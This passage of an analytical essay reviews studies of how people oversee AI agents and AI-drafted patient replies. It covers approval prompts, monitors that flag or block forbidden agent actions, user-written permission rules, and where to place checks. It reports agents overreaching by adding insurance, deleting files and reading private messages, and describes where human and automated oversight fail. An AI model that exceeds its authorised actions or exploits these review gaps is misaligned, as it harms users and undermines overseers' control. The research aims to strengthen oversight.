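*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that handlers who look things up when a request seems doubtful will often look up the wrong things. Its 36 participants supervised an agent whose work contained silent defects, which produce no visible error. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though the number of defects they found varied a lot.

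A log of clicks would therefore be a misleading measure of review. A handler who opens three attachments looks diligent, but she can't discover that the airline has already paid if none of them is the airline's refund record. The ledger avoids part of this problem by showing relevant events that were selected in advance.

A well-organised display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. This is some reason to expect the ledger's true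 benefit to be at the lower end of its interval. However, the displays and tasks were different, and the agent in this study was answering questions rather than asking for permission.

The volunteers in the ledger experiment always saw correct consequence statements, but real software will sometimes get them wrong. In a separate test without people, the ledger's monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. It also raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. When the monitor did not compare actions with the user's own restriction, it caught only 38% of cumulative violations, down from 86%, and false alarms rose to 12.5%. A generic warning that "this action sends data outside" is a poor substitute for quoting what the user said.

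If the software misses a violation, the reviewer sees a confident, tidy statement with nothing alarming in it, which is when automation bias does damage. Hossain and colleagues recognise this and call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries. That study seems to me more urgent than polishing the layout further.

The monitor was more effective when it could block actions itself. Two small language models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs without the block, and in six and seven with it. With the block, each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. When the record of earlier steps had gaps, blocking every action rated "unknown" cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. The paper proposes sending those cases to a person instead, with a clear account of what is missing. That seems sensible, because the software can decide the clear violations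 and the person receives fewer requests, all of which need human judgment.

### Standing rules that put off the decision

Another way to reduce the reviewer's work is to set rules in advance for whole classes of action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether ordinary people can write such rules themselves. In the study, 113 American adults from outside the software industry each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, errands and travel.

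The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those goals: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

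Some participants approved or refused every action. For others, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight through and sent ten to the participant. The rest set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

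| | Approve every action (34 people) | Automated review first (44 people) | Own standing rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Overreach actions that ran | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The required actions mostly went ahead under all three arrangements, so participants with rules took on more risk without gaining usefulness.

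The rules protected people so little because most were "ask" rules, which send the action back to the person as a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. When prompted, participants approved two-thirds of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

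The "ask" rules explain why standing rules didn't improve protection, but not why they made it worse. Protection got worse because people approved the returned requests at a higher rate than people with no rules did. If the 35 people had approved each type of action at the same rate as people with no rules, about 81 of the returned requests would have gone through. Adding the 15 that went through automatically gives a total of 39%, almost the same as the 40.3% for people with no rules.

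Selection may partly explain why people approved more. Somebody who dislikes an assistant reading private messages writes a "never" rule and stops getting those prompts, which leaves more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain all of the increase. Even if participants would have refused every action that a rule settled, results from the people who decided every action by hand suggest an approval rate of about 50% for the remaining prompts, well short of 66.8%. Perhaps writing a rule also makes people feel that they have already been careful. Yan's participants reported high control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least, but the study has no direct evidence of why they approved more.

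The breadth of the categories better explains why participants chose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. Before the simulated day began, participants answered two example questions in each category, and where their two answers differed, they chose "ask" in 53 of 66 cases. But every private-information action that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate there, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". When they wrote the rule, they couldn't have known that all those actions would be overreach.

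Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions that "ask" would send back to them, and using their repeated answers to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while asking about new ones. For reversible actions, a short countdown could let the user cancel. I find the narrower rules the most promising of these, provided the software doesn't learn them from careless approvals. If somebody clicks "yes" five times without reading and the software then proposes an "allow" rule, accepting it would let similar actions through without review.

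Real software would also have to match each tool to a rule, whereas the tools in the experiment were already matched. In a separate test on 120 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous, a language model assigned each tool to categories based on its description. A simulated "never" rule then failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Sending the model's uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%.

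The participants risked nothing, since the assistant had no access to their real money or messages. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, to bring its size closer to the others. This probably did not create the result, because the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those who took part before the addition. The definition of overreach is a bigger problem, because it counts unrequested actions that people may have wanted. Of the people who approved every action by hand, 88% allowed the call to the airport, and many of them may have been glad of it.

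### Placing checks within a long task

Both experiments kept the timing of the request constant, but timing also matters in a task with a dozen steps. If the agent asks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, but asking after every step saves the user little effort.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, started by watching eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking hotels and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, they usually followed the same sequence. Take a user who asks for a hotel from July 4:

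- Confirm: she compares the final screen with what she wanted and sees the wrong dates.
- Diagnose: she goes back to the last point she had checked and looks at each later step until she finds the one where the agent picked July 9.
- Correct: she tells the agent the right date.
- Redo: she waits while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

The researchers turned this sequence into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose that she has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. If every step has the same chance p of being right and the same costs, the formula is:

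T(i, j) = C + p^(j−i) × T\*(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1) × (1−p) × [(m−i) × D + K + (j−m+1) × R + T\*(m−1)]

The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j where the first error could occur. C is the time to confirm, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, K the time to write a correction and R the time for the agent to redo one step. T\*(j) is the expected time from step j to the end if all later checks are in the best places.

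The formula always adds C for the check. With probability p^(j−i), all the steps were right and the user moves on from j. Otherwise the first error is at some step m, and she inspects m−i steps, writes a correction, waits for the agent to redo steps m to j, and continues from the last good step. A computer can find the best next check from each starting point by working backwards from the end of the task. The full version lets reliability and the burden of checking and fixing vary from step to step, so it places more checks around steps that often fail.

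The trade-off shows up clearly with numbers. One task in the study was an eight-step shopping job, with 87.5% reliability per step and 20 seconds to redo a step. Let confirming take 10 seconds and inspecting a step take 3, values that the researchers used when simulating an image-editing task. By the formula, a single check at the end costs about 136 seconds in expected checking and repair. A check after every step costs about 118 seconds, and a check roughly every two steps costs about 89. (These totals leave out the agent's first run and the time to write corrections, which doesn't affect where the checks should go.)

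Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people, who each supervised a simulated agent with and without intermediate checks in three kinds of task: shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

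This average is probably too favourable. Every paired trial behind it contained an error, but the researchers' reliability figures imply that about a third of runs would contain none, and in those runs intermediate checks only add time. The agent's running time also made up 78% of the total. A person watching one agent saves some of that time when the agent has less work to repeat, but a claims handler would be answering other requests while the agent runs, so her saving depends mainly on the minutes she spends checking and diagnosing.

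The number of checks needed also depends on how reliable the agent is. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when reliability was 70% or lower, but only one check, at the end, when it was 99%. Their reliability figures came from agents available in 2025, which failed often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

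Errors still spread in newer systems. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gave agents long chains of dependent requests, found that the next request failed far more often when it built on an unnoticed mistake. Once someone had repaired the mistake, the work was as reliable as if there had never been one. This suggests checking each result before requesting anything that depends on it. A somewhat overcautious checker did little harm in tests with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Wrongly rejecting one correct result in ten reduced completed work by at most two percentage points over twenty requests. Rejecting half of the correct results lost most of the benefit of checking.

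Time alone is a bad guide when the agent is about to do something irreversible. The formula assumes that the agent can redo any step in R seconds, but it can't unsend an email or withdraw a leaked file. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating checks before changes that are consequential or hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where the action affects other people. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. For the travel insurer, this means a check before the $240 payment, even if a single review of the finished file would be more efficient under the formula, because that review would come too late to stop the payment.

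I worry more about a second assumption in the model, that whoever checks a step always judges it correctly. The software then treats all earlier steps as correct too. Yet participants in the researchers' preliminary study failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials, and volunteers in the ledger experiment approved many bad requests with the evidence in front of them. In one respect, missing an error at an intermediate check is worse than not checking at all, because the user won't look at those steps again when something goes wrong later. The formula would need a term for the chance that the user misses an error, and the ledger study suggests that this chance depends heavily on what the screen shows.

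### Why the error rates differ so much

In three experiments with plain prompts that each covered one action, people approved bad actions 40% to 86% of the time.

| Experiment | Bad prompts among all prompts | Who decided | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a coding session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 1,053 paid professional testers | 86% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 34 members of the public | 40% |
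| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 20 unpaid volunteers | 55% |

The base rate is a plausible explanation for the gap between the first row and the other two, since a tester who has approved dozens of harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. People miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes in laboratory searches and among radiologists and airport screeners. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), participants missed an average of 51.1% of positive cases when only 10% of cases were positive, and a smaller share when positives were common.

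But people don't consistently approve fewer bad requests when bad requests are more common. Bad requests were more common in the ledger study than in Yan's, and people approved more of them. In Yan's study, seven of the ten prompts that followed automated review were for overreach, compared with seven of 18 when people had to approve everything, yet the approval rate was slightly higher, at 46%. Perhaps ten prompts are too few for anyone to notice the difference. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Experience with other software may have taught them to expect harmless prompts, but in that case the share of bad prompts within the session doesn't explain the result.

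The experiments also differed in what counted as "bad". Anthropic used commands that it considered clearly dangerous, while some of the overreach in Yan's experiment was arguably helpful. Without the call to the airport, the approval rate in Yan's first group falls from 40% to 32%. In the ledger study, the conventional prompt showed neither the user's restriction nor the earlier steps, so even a perfectly attentive person could have approved report.csv. Part of the 55% is therefore due to missing information.

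The participants also had different tasks. Permission prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were coding, and the testers had to interpret shell commands. The volunteers in the ledger study only had to judge requests. Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language and had to supervise the assistant as they would a new employee. Each of these differences could plausibly raise the testers' rate, even if the base rate had no effect.

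Approval rates for legitimate requests would help show whether people who reject bad requests can recognize them or are just suspicious of all requests, but only two of the experiments report these rates. In Yan's first group, 94.1% of the required actions went ahead, and in the ledger study people approved 91.7% of legitimate requests with the conventional prompt. Both groups could therefore tell good requests from bad ones to some extent, and Yan's did so better.

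An experiment would settle how much the base rate matters if it changed only the share of bad requests, from a half to one in 50, and kept the people, prompts and definition of "bad" the same. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the base rate in future studies. Until someone runs that experiment, an office where 2% of requests are bad has no good reason to expect the ledger's 24.2% from its own handlers.

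## AI-drafted replies waiting in a doctor's inbox

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours and used recruited participants. Hospitals, by contrast, have months of records of staff answering their own patients with an AI draft on the screen.

A patient portal is a secure website or app through which patients write to their clinic. The messages land in an inbox inside the health record, next to refill requests and alerts about test results. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe how the drafting worked at Stanford:

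1. A patient writes. The health record software, made by a company called Epic, passes the message to a language model, which sorts it into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork.
2. The category determines the prompt, which is the set of written instructions for the drafting model. GPT-4 receives the prompt, the message, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note.
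3. The clinician sees the message and the draft together, and chooses "start with draft" or "start blank reply".
4. She edits or writes the reply, and sends it.

In an example from San Diego, a patient's knee had improved but their elbow hurt. The AI drafted a reply saying that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening sentence about the knee and replaced nearly everything else, explaining that x-rays would probably show little without an injury and that an examination should come first.

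The clinician approves a draft by sending it, because this queue has no "approve" button. Ignoring a draft is much less harmful than ignoring a coding agent's prompt, because she can still answer the patient herself. An ignored draft wastes the effort of producing it and looking at it.

### Most drafts go unused

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed audit logs (automatic records of who clicked what, and when) for 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. The use rate for the AI drafts was 19.4%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

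The 19.4% is almost certainly a share of replies. If it were a share of all drafts, staff would have used a draft in 97% of their replies, and Mandal and colleagues would be unlikely to call that low. If it is a share of replies, staff used only about 4% of the drafts, because they answered about a fifth of the messages and used the draft in about a fifth of those answers. NYU Stern, New York University's business school, reports more than 55,000 messages, which would mean roughly 11,000 replies and 2,100 used drafts.

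Earlier pilots produced figures that look comparable but count different things:

| Health system | Use rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, July–August 2023 | 20% | The average of 162 clinicians' individual rates, among replies for which a draft was available |
| Colorado, September 2023–March 2024 | 12% | 2,596 drafts used out of 21,323 generated |
| Wisconsin, 27 physicians | 17.5% | Drafts used; denominator unclear |
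| Wisconsin follow-up, with 17 nurses added | 35.8% | The same |
| Groningen, March–June 2024 | 58% | 529 of 919 replies by 100 physicians |

The Colorado figures come from *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024). The Wisconsin figures come from *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which summarises work by Afshar and colleagues. Colorado's denominator includes drafts for messages that may not have needed an answer, so its 12% could reflect the same behaviour as a higher rate elsewhere.

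Stanford's 20% is an average of clinicians' individual rates, so a clinician who sent three replies counts as much as one who sent 300. On average, each clinician had a draft available for 59.4 replies and used it in 8.6, so about 14.5% of all such replies started from a draft.

The Dutch rate is the outlier, but it falls when replies are checked for how much of the draft they kept. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) compared each draft with the reply that the physician sent. Of the 529 replies that started from a draft, only 227 had a word match of 10% or more with it. That is 43% of those replies, or a quarter of all replies. Some physicians may have clicked the wrong button and then deleted the text. The 43% is rough, because by a second measure of overlap, many of the draft's words survived in the other replies. The rate also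 ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, although all specialties had the same prompts.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published from 2023 to 2025. It found that adoption was low in the live pilots and that nearly every draft needed editing. Most of those pilots used GPT-4, and newer models may well write drafts that staff prefer.

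### Reading a draft takes time too

The best evidence on how drafts affect physicians' time comes from the San Diego study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 25 of 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately and the other 27 to wait three weeks. Another 70 physicians in the same departments had no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased the time between opening a message and starting a reply by 21.8% (95% interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be due to chance, and replies became 17.9% longer.

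The median reading time had been about 26 seconds, so the increase was about six seconds. The elbow draft was 103 words, which takes about 25 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Physicians therefore probably glanced at most drafts before choosing a button. That is reasonable if they are about to discard the draft, but if they use it, they have to read it carefully while editing. The log doesn't record that reading separately from typing.

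The other hospitals had broadly similar results. Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in time at Stanford. In Groningen, physicians who kept a good part of the draft started typing later but typed for less time, so their median total was 153 seconds, compared with 157 for a blank reply. Those who started from the draft but discarded most of it took 171 seconds.

Mandal and colleagues found that replies in New York went out 6.76% faster with AI drafts, even though staff took slightly more steps in the inbox. *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, puts the saving at about 20 seconds a message. But for each message that staff answered, four others also had drafts. Spending more than five seconds looking at each of those four would cancel the saving. Nobody has measured how long staff look at drafts for messages they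 don't answer, so it is unclear whether New York saved any time overall.

Clinicians can still find the work easier. At Stanford, the average score on a 100-point workload scale fell from 61 to 47 during the pilot, and so did reported exhaustion. Fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys and there was no comparison group, so the size of the drop isn't reliable. But the result suggests why a hospital might keep a tool that saves no time.

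### The right topic and the wrong content

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to estimate the editing directly. They collected 146,000 conversations from 2020 to 2024, each with a patient's message and the clinician's reply. They used about 144,000 of these to train models, and their test sets held 100 to 300 messages each. Language models then answered a sample of the messages, and the researchers compared the results with the clinicians' replies. No clinician edited the drafts, so this was not a test of a queue in use.

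For one test set, paid clinicians wrote careful replies to 300 real messages. Another AI model took each of these replies sentence by sentence and looked for the same content in the draft. Call the matching content M, the content a clinician would have to add A, and the content she would have to delete D:

precision = M / (M + D)

recall = M / (M + A)

Drafts from models with no special preparation had 7% precision and 26% recall. A clinician would have to delete 93% of the draft and write about three-quarters of the reply herself to arrive at the expert's version. The drafts did much better, with a combined score of 0.58 out of 1, on a looser test of whether they covered the same kinds of subject, such as test results or follow-up plans. The elbow draft likewise addressed the right complaint but gave advice the physician didn't want.

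The models were particularly weak at asking questions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI-written reply suggested adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

These scores probably overstate how much editing doctors would need to do, because two good replies to the same patient can differ greatly and a busy doctor may accept one she wouldn't have written. The models tested on real messages were also small ones that a hospital can run on its own computers. Adapting the models improved performance by 33%, but from a low baseline. The combined content score rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on the real messages and from 0.16 to 0.20 on a partly synthetic set.

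Dartmouth says that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves, but the researchers have yet to measure editing time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the doctor changes less than 30% of it. He also reports that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. In the Dutch timings, short replies that kept a good part of the draft took a median of 117 seconds, also about 25% less than replies of similar length started from a blank page. But there were only 53 of these replies, and they were the cases where the draft had proved useful.

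### Nurses and doctors want different drafts

In Colorado, 11 of the 12 nurses surveyed said the drafts let them reply more quickly, compared with 20 of the 43 physicians and other senior clinicians. Eight of the 12 nurses saw minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of the 43 senior clinicians. English and colleagues suggest that doctors receive more complex messages, which are harder for the model. Nine of the 12 nurses also said the drafts let them answer without forwarding the message to a doctor, which may be another reason nurses value them.

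At Stanford, nurses in the digestive and liver clinics used 29% of the available drafts, while primary care nurses used 11% and were the group least likely to recommend the tool. Only four primary care nurses took part, so one or two people could have produced that result. The eight pharmacists had the highest rate, 44%, perhaps because their messages vary less.

In New York, physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so a single prompt will suit some of them badly. English and colleagues propose that the software should recognise who will receive the message and draft accordingly, which seems sensible but is untested in these pilots.

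### Faults that doctors sent on

So far the staff look like demanding editors who reject most of what the model writes. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a bad draft when the doctor does work from it, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors around Baltimore and Washington and asked them to review and edit 18 drafted replies to fictional patients. Four drafts contained faults. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, these were:

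- an error in the name of a medication;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each of four faults in AI-drafted replies, 13 to 15 of 20 doctors failed to correct it adequately. Only five doctors dealt with a child's emergency, and one corrected all four faults. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

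Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each fault, so at least four doctors per draft changed something but left the fault in place. A hospital that counts edits as proof of review would record that those doctors had reviewed the draft carefully.

A doctor can notice a wrong drug name by reading the draft closely. A missed emergency is harder to notice, because a draft that attributes a child's symptoms to a stomach bug may be coherent. To notice it, she has to read the patient's message and form her own view of what is wrong with the child. Showing her the message alone for a moment before the draft appears might help, although nobody tried it here.

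After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. Sound drafts are probably more common than that in some real inboxes, which would strengthen this effect.

There are also reasons to expect doctors to do better at work than in the simulation. The patients were fictional, and the doctors had to review every draft, whereas in a clinic they can start a blank reply. In Wisconsin, staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If that figure and the use rates there are both shares of all drafts, roughly 7% to 14% of used drafts went out nearly untouched, far below the 35% to 45% in the simulation. And because all 20 doctors had drafts, the simulation doesn't show how many would have missed the same emergency when writing from scratch. The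 two-thirds figure is a warning, but it comes from only 20 people and four faults, so it shouldn't be used as a rate for planning.

### Why a higher use rate can mean worse oversight

A hospital that has paid for drafts will want the use rate to rise, but a rise isn't evidence that staff are engaging with the AI system and supervising it. The rate records only which button somebody clicked at the start. It goes up when a doctor clicks "start with draft" and sends the text unread, and down when a doctor spots an emergency the draft missed and starts a blank reply. A low rate isn't evidence of supervision either, since a doctor who never looks at the drafts also produces one.

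More use also exposes more patients to whatever the reviewers miss:

faulty replies sent = replies × use rate × share of used drafts with a serious fault × share of those faults missed

If 10% of the drafts doctors use have a serious fault, and doctors miss two-thirds of those faulty drafts, then at a use rate of 20%, about 13 of every 1,000 replies would reach patients with a serious fault. At Groningen's 58%, about 39 would. To keep the number at 13, the share of faulty drafts would have to fall from 10% to about 3.4%.

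The comparison leaves out the mistakes doctors make without AI. On these numbers, 6.7% of replies based on a draft contain a serious mistake. If doctors make serious mistakes in more than 6.7% of the replies they write without a draft, using drafts more often would make patients safer. None of these studies measured both rates in the same clinic.

The 10% is invented, and the real share is hard to determine. A physician who reviewed 100 of Stanford's drafts for *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found at least one error in 57. That rate is too high for drafts in general, because the researchers took half of the sample from drafts that an automatic checker had flagged, and the checker flagged only about a fifth of all drafts. The overall error rate would be lowest if all 50 flagged drafts had errors, along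 with seven of the other 50. Even then, weighting the two halves by their normal proportions gives an error in about a third of all drafts.

Many of those errors wouldn't hurt anyone, since the list included unclear instructions and breaches of clinic procedure. In a simulated oncology study by a different Chen and colleagues (2024), which Hu and colleagues summarise, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Staff presumably discard some of the worst drafts, so the share of drafts this dangerous should be lower among those they use, but the pilots don't report that figure.

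A hospital needs to know how often faults in drafts survive into the replies, and it can't learn this from its own records without a second reviewer or planted tests. The health record can make a superficial check look complete. San Diego's software added a line to replies by default, telling the patient that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the text. A doctor who had changed nothing would still have sent that line unless she removed it.

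### Which changes raised use

The pilots tried several improvements, with uneven evidence:

| Change | Evidence about use |
|---|---|
| Revising the prompt, New York | Use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians |
| Revising the prompt, Wisconsin | No change in use, but fewer "thumbs down" ratings |
| Adding nurses, Wisconsin | Use was 35.8% in the follow-up, compared with 17.5% earlier |
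| Adding the doctor's last assessment and plan to the prompt, Colorado | Tried in the clinics; no separate measurement of its effect on use |
| Adapting models to clinicians' replies, Dartmouth | Better scores in tests without users |
| Drafting only where a draft is likely to help, New York | Proposed, not tested |

The New York rise is the best evidence that better prompts lead to more use, but the study was observational, and staff may also have become used to the tool or learned which messages it handled well. Physicians in Wisconsin disliked fewer drafts after the revision but didn't use more of them, which is a reason for caution. Hu and colleagues also describe work by Yan and colleagues (2024), who are unrelated to the standing-rules experiment. After several rounds of prompt changes, doctors judged significantly more drafts fit to send or edit, but this doesn't show that they would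 use more of them during a busy workday.

Giving the model a patient's recent notes is appealing because specific advice depends on what the doctor decided last time. In one Colorado case, a patient asked about "knuckle swallow in the morning". The model correctly interpreted "swallow" as swelling and connected it to the rheumatoid arthritis in her last note. Guo and colleagues report that several studies link this kind of context with better drafts. But old notes can make a draft sound better informed than it is, and a doctor may then check it less.

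An automatic checker could point reviewers to likely faults before they send a reply. Chen and colleagues built one that compares each draft with up to five earlier replies to similar messages. It flagged 36 of the 100 drafts in their test, while the physician found errors in 57, so at least 21 faulty drafts would have reached the doctor without a warning. When it named a specific type of error, the physician agreed 44% of the time. Doctors might reasonably look harder at flagged drafts, but they risk treating the others as cleared, as people did in the prescribing experiments when an alert failed to appear.

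The change with the strongest case, and probably the simplest, is to draft replies only for messages likely to benefit from one. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the New York researchers think generating text for every message creates clutter, and that they suggest this selective approach for future systems. The clearest messages to leave without a draft are those that need no reply.

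If 1,000 messages arrived in New York's proportions, staff would answer 200 and use about 39 drafts. With a filter that recognised 90% of the messages that will get a reply and wrongly selected 20% of the rest, the software would write 340 drafts instead of 1,000, and staff would use about 35 of them. The filter would remove four useful drafts along with 656 that staff would not have used.

The use rate would be a poor guide to whether this had worked. It would rise from 3.9% to 10.3% as a share of drafts, fall from 19.4% to about 17.5% as a share of all replies, and stay the same as a share of replies with a draft available, which is how Stanford counted it. The hospital would do better to measure the total time staff spend in the inbox, including on messages they don't answer.

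Such a filter would leave 20 messages that need a reply without a draft, and a hurried doctor could learn to treat a missing draft as a sign that the patient needs nothing. If one of those messages described the child with diabetic ketoacidosis, that habit could do far more harm than the clutter. The filter should therefore affect only whether a message gets a draft, not its place in the inbox. A clinic could also avoid prediction by letting staff request a draft after they have read the message and decided to answer. In San Diego in January 2024, drafts took an average of 55 seconds to appear, which is too long to wait for a two-line reply, but a faster model would make this option practical.

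## Approval requests sent by email, chat, phone notification and phone call

### Abnormal scans in an electronic inbox

Doctors were receiving test results in their inboxes long before AI drafts, and ignoring a test result can do far more harm. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009), Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked critical imaging alerts at a US Veterans Affairs hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics from November 2007 to June 2008. No AI system was involved, but much like requests in an approval queue, the alerts were meant to get a particular person to look at something and act.

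When a radiologist saw a finding that needed action, such as a possible lung tumour, she marked it with a code, and the software alerted the clinician who had ordered the scan. The alert appeared in a window that opened whenever the clinician logged on or switched to another patient's record, though the clinician could bypass it. An alert stayed in the window for two weeks or until the clinician opened it.

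Of 123,638 imaging studies, 1,196 produced an alert. Nobody opened 217 of these alerts (18.1%) within two weeks. After four weeks, 92 alerts (7.7%) had led to no follow-up. The researchers established this by reading the patient's record and then phoning the clinician. Of those 92 scans, 26 later led to a new diagnosis, which was cancer in 11 cases.

Opening an alert made surprisingly little difference. Follow-up was missing for 7.3% of the alerts that somebody had opened and 9.7% of those that nobody had, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These percentages correspond to about 71 opened alerts and 21 unopened ones. A manager who chased only the unopened alerts would have missed three-quarters of the failures and bothered clinicians about 196 scans that somebody was already dealing with. (Clinicians could read a scan report in the patient's record without ever clicking on the alert.)

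The design of the window may explain some of the failures among opened alerts. Opening an alert removed it, so a clinician who glanced at one between patients had nothing left on the screen to remind her. An approval queue should therefore keep a request on the list until somebody decides it.

Sending the alert to two people didn't help. When a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered the scan, the software also alerted the patient's regular doctor. The odds that nobody opened the alert were about twice as high with two recipients as with one, and so were the odds that nobody followed it up (odds ratio 1.99, 95% interval 1.06 to 3.48), even though the study counted an alert as opened or followed up if either clinician did so. Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was taking care of it. Seven of the clinicians they phoned volunteered that somebody else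 was responsible. Patients whose scans came from a trainee or a specialist may also have been harder to follow for other reasons, so the second recipient may not explain all of the difference.

For 206 alerts, the radiologist also told a clinician by phone or face to face. These alerts had about one-eighth the odds of missing follow-up (odds ratio 0.12, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.38). The comparison can't fairly show how much a phone call helps, because radiologists called only about emergencies and life-threatening findings, which clinicians would probably have treated faster anyway.

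The researchers' own phone calls are a better hint. When they reached clinicians who had done nothing for four weeks, they encouraged them to act. A week later, clinicians had taken the appropriate action in 46 of the 92 cases. There was no comparison group, but it seems unlikely that clinicians would have acted in half the cases that week without a call. In the other half, they still hadn't acted, even after a conversation about a named patient.

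A phone call also allows read-back. The listener writes down the patient's name and the result and repeats them, and the caller confirms or corrects them. This catches an error such as "left lung" for "right lung" within seconds. Singh and colleagues counted any conversation, so their figures don't isolate the effect of read-back. In principle, read-back establishes that a particular person received the message correctly, which a click on an alert does not, though that person may still not act on it.

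The Houston study is about ignored messages and provides no evidence on rubber-stamping, since the alerts had no "approve" button. It is also old, and today's inboxes may work better.

### Number matching in sign-in requests

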